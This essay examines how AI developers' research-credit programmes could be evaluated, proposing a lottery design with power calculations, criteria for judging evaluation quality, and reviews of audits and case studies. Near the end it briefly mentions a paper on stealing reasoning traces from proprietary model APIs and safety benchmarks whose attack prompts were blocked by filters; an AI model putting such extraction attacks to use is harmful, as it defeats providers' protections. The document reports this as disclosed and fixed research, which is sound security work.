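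Biologists and geographers were also using a tool to study something else, and the supplier had little to fear from their findings. In that respect, the mice and satellite images are more like Anthropic's AI for Science credits than credits for evaluating Claude. Twitter is a closer comparison because some of the research was about hate speech and false information on the platform itself. After X sued a non-profit that had documented hate speech there, about half of the researchers in the Coalition's survey said they increasingly feared legal trouble. Lower prices would not remove that fear, and they may not reassure an AI evaluator who expects to lose an account.

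Cheaper access probably brings in more researchers, particularly those with little money. But nobody can use studies of access to lab mice or satellite images to estimate how many evaluations another $1,000 in API credits would produce.

### A lottery among qualified applicants

A developer or public agency could measure the effect of cheaper access directly by awarding credits through a lottery among applicants who had passed an independent eligibility check. Applicants who lost the draw would form the comparison group. Before the draw, the two groups would on average have the same experience, funding and connections, so if recipients then published more evaluations, by a margin too large to be chance, the credits would be the cause.

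A lottery need not reduce the number of grants, because a scheme with more good applicants than it can fund has to turn some away whatever method it uses.

The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the comparison group who publish an evaluation, and p₂ is the share of recipients who do. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% if the credits have no effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

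Nobody knows the true shares, so suppose that 20% of the comparison group and 30% of recipients publish an evaluation. Then n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 people in each group. That means 58 evaluations from the comparison group and 87 from recipients, so the credits produce 29 extra evaluations. At $1,000 per recipient, the grants cost $290,000, or $10,000 per extra evaluation. Someone who counted acknowledgements would attribute all 87 evaluations to the credits, at about $3,300 each.

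A smaller effect is much more expensive to detect:

| Share of recipients who publish, against 20% of the comparison group | People in each group | Total credits | Credits per extra evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 80 | $80,000 | $5,000 |
| 30% | about 290 | $290,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% | about 1,090 | $1.09 million | $20,000 |
| 22% | about 6,500 | $6.5 million | $50,000 |

Even a successful lottery would give only a rough estimate of what each extra evaluation costs. With 290 people in each group, a measured gap of ten percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of seven points. Each extra evaluation would cost about $5,900 if the true gap were 17 points and about $33,000 if it were three. A funder could conclude that the credits had some effect but might still not know whether they were good value.

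People in the comparison group receive no credits, so adding more of them is a cheap way to improve the estimate. A lottery with 207 recipients and 621 comparison members would have the same statistical power as one with 290 in each group, and would save $83,000 in grants. The organisers would have to track another 248 people, which takes staff time.

The large developers could easily run this study. Anthropic already receives thousands of applications a month, and the $290,000 cost is less than a quarter of what OpenAI gave to the National AI Research Resource pilot.

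Whether $10,000 is a reasonable price depends on what else the money could do. At $50 an hour, it would pay for 200 hours of staff time. If evaluators mostly lack people to design tests and score answers, those hours could produce more than one extra evaluation.

A third group could help to identify whether cost or the terms of access are the obstacle. Its members would receive no credits but would get higher rate limits and a written promise that the developer would not suspend them for the tests in their proposal. If 20% of the comparison group published, compared with 22% of those with credits and 32% of those with better terms, the developer should change its terms before spending more on grants. A fourth group that received both could be used to test whether credits work only in combination with better terms.

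### What to count, and when

The main outcome could be whether an applicant publishes an evaluation of any released AI model within two years of the draw. Reports, datasets and preprints should count as well as journal papers, since much AI research never reaches a journal. The organisers would need to define "evaluation" in advance, for example as new runs on a named model with the results reported.

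Counting only evaluations of the donor's models would exaggerate the effect. A researcher who planned to test GPT-6 Astra may switch to Claude after winning credits from Anthropic, much as Twitter researchers moved to Reddit. Claude then gets one more evaluation and OpenAI's model gets one fewer. Anthropic might consider that a success, but the public gains no additional evaluation. The organisers can count evaluations of all models and report the donor's separately.

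The Twitter count shows why the organisers should not stop checking too early. OpenAI's credits last 12 months, and a recipient who uses the last of them in December may not publish until the following summer. Checking after one year and again after two would also help show whether the credits produced additional evaluations or sped up ones that would have happened anyway. If recipients are ten points ahead after a year but only two points ahead after two, the credits mainly helped people finish sooner. That still has some value when the model under test may soon be withdrawn.

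A count of people who published at least once does not distinguish a team with five evaluations from a team with one. The organisers should therefore also record the total number of evaluations, though one very productive team can distort it. They should record each applicant's country, career stage and other funding before the draw, to see whether credits most help the applicants with the least money. With 290 people in each group, they could detect only large differences between such subgroups. Vulnerability reports sent privately to a developer would need a separate count, made with the developer's help. The lottery could also allow a fair comparison of quality, if the reviewers did not know who had received credits.

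The organisers should search for the evaluations themselves. If they relied on a questionnaire, recipients might answer more often out of gratitude or because they hoped for another grant. Whoever does the search should not know which group each person belongs to.

The analysis should also count everyone in the group to which the draw assigned them. Some recipients will never use their credits, and leaving them out would mean comparing only the keenest recipients with all the applicants who were turned down. People in the comparison group who buy their own credits should stay in the analysis too, because buying access is one result of being turned down.

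People in the comparison group could receive the same grant in a later round. Anthropic considers applications every month, so someone who misses out in March could win in April. If 20% of the comparison group eventually received the grant and benefited as much as the first recipients, the share of that group who published would rise from 20% to 22%. The gap would shrink from ten points to eight, and the study would need about 470 people in each group instead of 290. A ban on reapplying for the whole two years would prevent this, but it would be harsh on applicants. Promising everyone a grant at the end may lead people to wait for the free credits and put off work they would otherwise have paid for.

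### Effects on people who did not win

A recipient might share test questions, scoring code or saved replies with a colleague in the comparison group, who then publishes an evaluation too. The credits would have caused both evaluations, but the second would add to the comparison group's total and make the credits look less effective than they are. The organisers can reduce this problem by selecting whole research groups at random instead of individuals. They would need more applicants, because colleagues tend to have similar outcomes. With two applicants in every group and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the number needed would rise by 30%, from 290 to 377.

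Recipients can also displace other evaluators. Suppose two teams plan to test whether models give worse medical advice in Hindi, and only one wins credits in the lottery. If that team publishes first, the other may drop the project. Comparing winners with losers would then show a gain of one evaluation, even though at least one would have been done without any grant.

Organisers could measure both effects by varying the share of winners between rounds. They might fund 20% of qualified applicants in some months and 60% in others, choosing the months at random, and then compare only the applicants who missed out. If those from the 60% months published less, recipients were probably crowding them out. If they published more, they were probably benefiting from shared work. This would need many rounds, and teams in one month can still affect teams in another.

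A lottery among applicants cannot measure all of a subsidy's effects. Some people start planning an evaluation only because they have heard about the scheme, and they may carry on even if they lose the lottery. Others never apply but later use data that a recipient published. The Landsat study captured benefits of this kind because it covered all research on a place, regardless of who had paid for the images.

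### Registering the study

A developer that runs such a lottery would like to announce that its grants produce independent scrutiny, and it could choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. If the credits had no effect and the developer tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The organisers should therefore register one main outcome before the draw, along with the eligibility rules, the definition of an evaluation, the dates of both searches and the method of analysis. They could base the draw on a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a national lottery on a date announced in advance, so that anyone could check that the developer had not moved a critic into the comparison group. An outside team should do the analysis and have a written right to publish it, even if the credits achieved nothing.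 Applicants would have to agree at the start to let this team search for their work and see how many credits they had spent.

A developer that does not want to award grants by lottery could have an outside team study its past applications instead. If its reviewers scored them, the team could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar. The comparison would need many borderline applicants, and its results would apply only to them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions scores in its programme description.

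## Judging whether the evaluations are any better

A lottery could show whether credits lead to better evaluations as well as more of them, but only if reviewers agreed in advance on what makes an evaluation good. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's research credits, that give academics access to leading models. Seven reported no measure of use or results. The number of awards is a poor substitute for such measures, because an award may lead to no research. Lavinda won a free AI workspace for a research team and asked the university whether the team could use it, but had no answer 18 days later.

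### What to look for in an evaluation

A useful definition of quality lets two reviewers reach the same verdict on the same paper. They can start by checking whether the paper tested a suitable model. A study of what AI can do now should test a model close to the best available at the time, while a study of a hospital's chatbot should test that chatbot, however old it is.

An evaluation paper should give the exact model version, the dates of the tests and the main settings, such as whether the model could reason at length or use tools. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) lists the API name and provider of each of its eight models and dates the tests to July and August 2026. Readers can therefore see that one of the models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. But an undated name such as "gpt-4o" may not identify a single version.

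Evaluators should run their tests enough times that the margin of error is smaller than any difference they claim. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, ran its full set of prompts three times on each of seven models. The share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4, a gap much larger than the variation between runs.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. On the safety test *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters in their APIs blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore measure the filters, and running the test more times would not show how the models themselves behave. Adan and colleagues add that a test should fit the setting it is meant to inform. A clinic in Kampala may learn very little from a rigorous test of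 medical advice in American English.

Another team should be able to repeat an evaluation from the published prompts and scoring rules, but sometimes the provider makes this impossible by withdrawing the model. *TukaBench* (2026) tested the safety of models in African languages, but could report only the results already collected for Grok 3 and Grok 4 because the provider withdrew them during testing.

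A sound study can still add little to what is already known. TukaBench covers languages that standard safety tests seldom include, so it adds more than another mathematics test in English would. Reviewers can check whether a finding is new by looking for it in the report the developer published with the model.

Reviewers should resist adding these points up into a single score. Ten thousand runs cannot rescue a test that measures a filter by mistake.

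### How far academic tests trail the best models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how outdated the models in academic evaluations are. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Most of these papers test what models can do in fields such as medicine, education and programming, so they are not a sample of safety evaluations. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and two people coded a sample to check its accuracy.

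To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. Epoch AI's method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models can share a scale even if they took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores have any meaning. For each paper:

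gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap across the 12,668 papers with a score was 10.45. That is about a third larger than the gap of 7.9 that a paper would have if it tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and the best model available had been Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). Only 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most authors do not report. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers and found a test date in 18% of them. For the rest, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84, because better models had come out by publication, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83.

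Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but it may not hold for the other papers. Papers in medicine gave a date much more often than papers in programming (28% against 5%). The papers with readable full text also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap in 2024 was only 2.21.

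Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in the papers improved at about two-thirds of that pace. The gap did not grow steadily. The median was 12.63 in 2023, when many researchers tested GPT-3.5 although GPT-4 was available. It fell in 2024, as GPT-4 became the most common choice, and then jumped to 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards.

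Gringras and Salahshoor note that a paper isn't wrong just because the models it tested were far behind the frontier. They did not rerun any of the tests on newer models. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI lagged further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

### Old models, cheaper siblings and vague reports

Researchers may test a model that newer ones have overtaken, or choose a weaker and usually cheaper model from a current family, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor counted the papers whose researchers could have used a stronger model from the same family that came out within 90 days of the tested one and was available when the tests took place. They found 4,014, just under a third of the papers with a score.

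The median difference between siblings was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the dataset are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is a day earlier, puts the pair outside the 90-day limit and lowers the median to 8.54, although the number of papers with a stronger sibling barely changes. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median difference is zero.

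Vague reporting makes the overall gap look larger than it is. Many authors wrote only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the 189 of these papers whose full text named the OpenAI model, that assumption overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none. If every unversioned "ChatGPT" were instead the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap across all papers would fall from 10.45 to 2.21. This second assumption is too generous, though, because among such papers with tests after GPT-4o came out, 46 of the 75 that named a model had used an older one.

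Papers often leave out important settings too. Of the 524 papers that tested a model able to reason at length, 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Fewer than 6% of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every relevant setting.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested, and this became more common each year. Someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may never learn that the researchers tested a small model with reasoning off.

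Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model name, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper claims to describe the best models or a cheaper class. A paper could report all three in about two sentences.

### Which failures credits could fix

Gringras and Salahshoor did not establish why researchers chose these models. Possible reasons include cost, limited access, habit, slow publication and a wish to compare results with earlier work. They also did not record who funded each paper, so their data cannot show whether subsidised studies used newer models than unsubsidised ones.

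Cost does not explain some of the pattern well. GPT-4o and GPT-4 were still the two most common choices in early 2026, but a researcher short of money could probably have bought better answers for less from a newer small model, because the price of a given level of ability had been falling fast. It seems more likely that projects using the older models began in 2024 and took two years to publish.

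Credits should help most when a researcher wanted to test the stronger model in a family but could not afford it. Some will have had good reasons to test the cheaper one, for instance because their hospital or school uses it.

Money cannot speed up peer review. The best models gain 12.5 points a year, so a 180-day wait adds about six points to the gap between the tested models and the best ones. But credits could pay for a second round of tests on the newest model just before publication, which would cost little for short questions.

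Slow review may also help explain why the median gap was 12.63 in journals and 2.91 in preprints on arXiv. But the 180-day assumption probably exaggerates the contrast. Preprints often appear soon after the tests, so the assumption compares them with earlier, weaker rivals. It compares a journal article that took a year to appear with later, stronger ones.

| Failure | Could credits fix it? | What else would help |
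|---|---|---|
| Weaker sibling tested | Yes, if price was the reason | Asking authors to justify the choice |
| Old model tested | Partly | Advice on current models when the project starts |
| Too few runs | Usually | A more modest claim |
| Better models out before publication | Only by paying for new tests | Faster review, or a preprint |
| Version, date or settings missing | No | A condition of the grant or of publication |
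| Broad claims about "AI" | No | Stricter editors |
| Filter tested instead of the model | No | Access to a version without the filter |
| Model withdrawn | No | A promise to keep it available |

A credit scheme can improve reporting if it does more than provide credits. Its administrators could ask recipients for the model version, dates and settings before accepting another application. The developer could supply some of these details from the account's usage records.

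Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028. A narrower gap would be encouraging, but showing that the subsidies narrowed it would require comparing the models that lottery winners tested with those that losers tested.

### What outsiders cover that developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' own reporting with outside evaluations. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The comparison covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

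Each subject received a score from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant concrete results with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the results properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They scored developers' reports on all seven subjects, with a zero for every omission, but found outside studies by searching for work on each subject. A developer that covered two subjects in full detail and omitted five would average 0.86, while an outside paper that covered one subject equally well could score 3. The figures are good evidence that developers leave a lot out but weaker evidence that outsiders do more careful work, especially since the scores measure how detailed a report is, not whether the test was sound.

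Some of the omissions are recent. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. In one of ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that build models, someone from a company said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

Outsiders with API access can test for bias or harmful content, but only the developer knows how much electricity it used for training or what it paid its content moderators. More API credit would not give outsiders that information. 8% of developers' release reports covered data and moderation labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it.

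Outside evaluators also concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones. Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google pay for more tests of models that already get the most attention. A public funder that wanted broader coverage could pay for tests of less popular models.

### When an outside test changes something

An evaluation has clearly been useful if it leads a developer to change its product or its claims. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a weakness that the researchers reported to several providers, which then added protections. By August 2026 the original attacks no longer reproduced the paper's main results. A reviewer who checked only for reproducibility would mark the paper down because providers had acted on its findings, so it helps that the researchers recorded the change and its cause.

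That study used about $30,000 of API credits, 30 times the standard research grant. The statement that gives this total omits who paid. A fuller account can be short, as in the funding statement of *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026), which lists under $500 of credits from a research programme, a $289 bill and the person who paid it, and a free quota from the model's vendor worth less than $1.

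Outside criticism can change a developer's claims too. METR, which takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, expected Anthropic to make changes after its critical review of May 2026. Meta's specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick created a misleading impression, which Arena corrected by testing the version that anyone could download. Arena did not need credits from Meta for that test.

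A newer model can do better on an evaluation without the evaluation having influenced its developer. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 on CAREBench, but the researchers tested both models for the same paper, so the paper's findings cannot have prompted the improvement.

None of these changes is known to have come from a study that used a developer's research credits. Such cases may exist, but they will be hard to find as long as papers omit who paid for access to the model and credit schemes do not track the results of the studies they support.

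### A checklist for one subsidised study

A reader could apply these criteria to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can tell who wrote a text. Given only an anonymous review written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 cases.

The paper acknowledges Google's Gemini Academic Program for credits, and also Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. One co-author works at Google DeepMind and another at Pangram.

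| Question | Answer for this study |
|---|---|
| Are the models current? | Yes. They include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. |
| Does the paper give versions and settings? | Yes, including each model's reasoning level, though the levels differ. |
| Are there enough runs? | Yes for the conference reviews. Some other sets are small. |
| Is the test valid? | Yes for the conference reviews. Part of the work on AI-written text relies on Pangram's labels. |
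| Can others repeat it? | The prompts are public, but the conference reviews are confidential. |
| Does it cover a neglected risk? | Yes, the loss of anonymity. |
| Is the finding new to the developers? | Someone would have to check their release reports. |
| Could the payer have affected the results? | The main finding does not favour Google or Pangram, but cost left a gap elsewhere. |

The conference reviews are a strong test because nobody had published the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A co-author who had helped to run the conference had the true names and ran the tests alone, with approval from an ethics board. This protected the reviewers, but an outside team cannot check the most striking result without the conference's records.

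With 15,136 reviews, the margin of error on a result of 55% is less than one percentage point either way, or somewhat more because many reviewers wrote several reviews. The paper's figure of 78% for reviews in the *Nature* family of journals is based on at most 90 texts, so its margin is about nine points. Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on a set of Reddit comments, and its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%.

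Claude Opus 5.5, which named 49% of the conference reviewers, ran at a medium reasoning level, while Fable 5.2 ran at a high one. This difference could have made the comparison unfair, but in a separate test on Reddit accounts at least slightly familiar to the models, raising the level from medium to high changed each model's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The validity of the work on AI-written text is more mixed. The researchers had no independent record of whether a person or a model had written each of 1,000 recent news articles, so they compared the models' answers with those of Pangram, a sponsor's product. A model that agrees with Pangram may be making the same mistakes.

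There is little sign that the credits biased the main finding. Anthropic's two models were best at naming reviewers, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third with 38%. The results were unfavourable to Pangram, since general-purpose models matched its detector and GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price.

The effect of money is easier to see in what the team left out. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 told human from AI work most accurately, and was especially good at judging whose ideas a text contained. Desai and colleagues could not afford to run it on the full set of more than 36,000. They did run Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on that set, so Google's support did not confine them to Google's models. But a reader who looks only at the full results will miss the strongest performer. Credits from Anthropic might have paid for the full run,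 though a standard grant might not have been enough, since running even GPT-6.1 Sol on the whole set would cost about $1,000 at list price.
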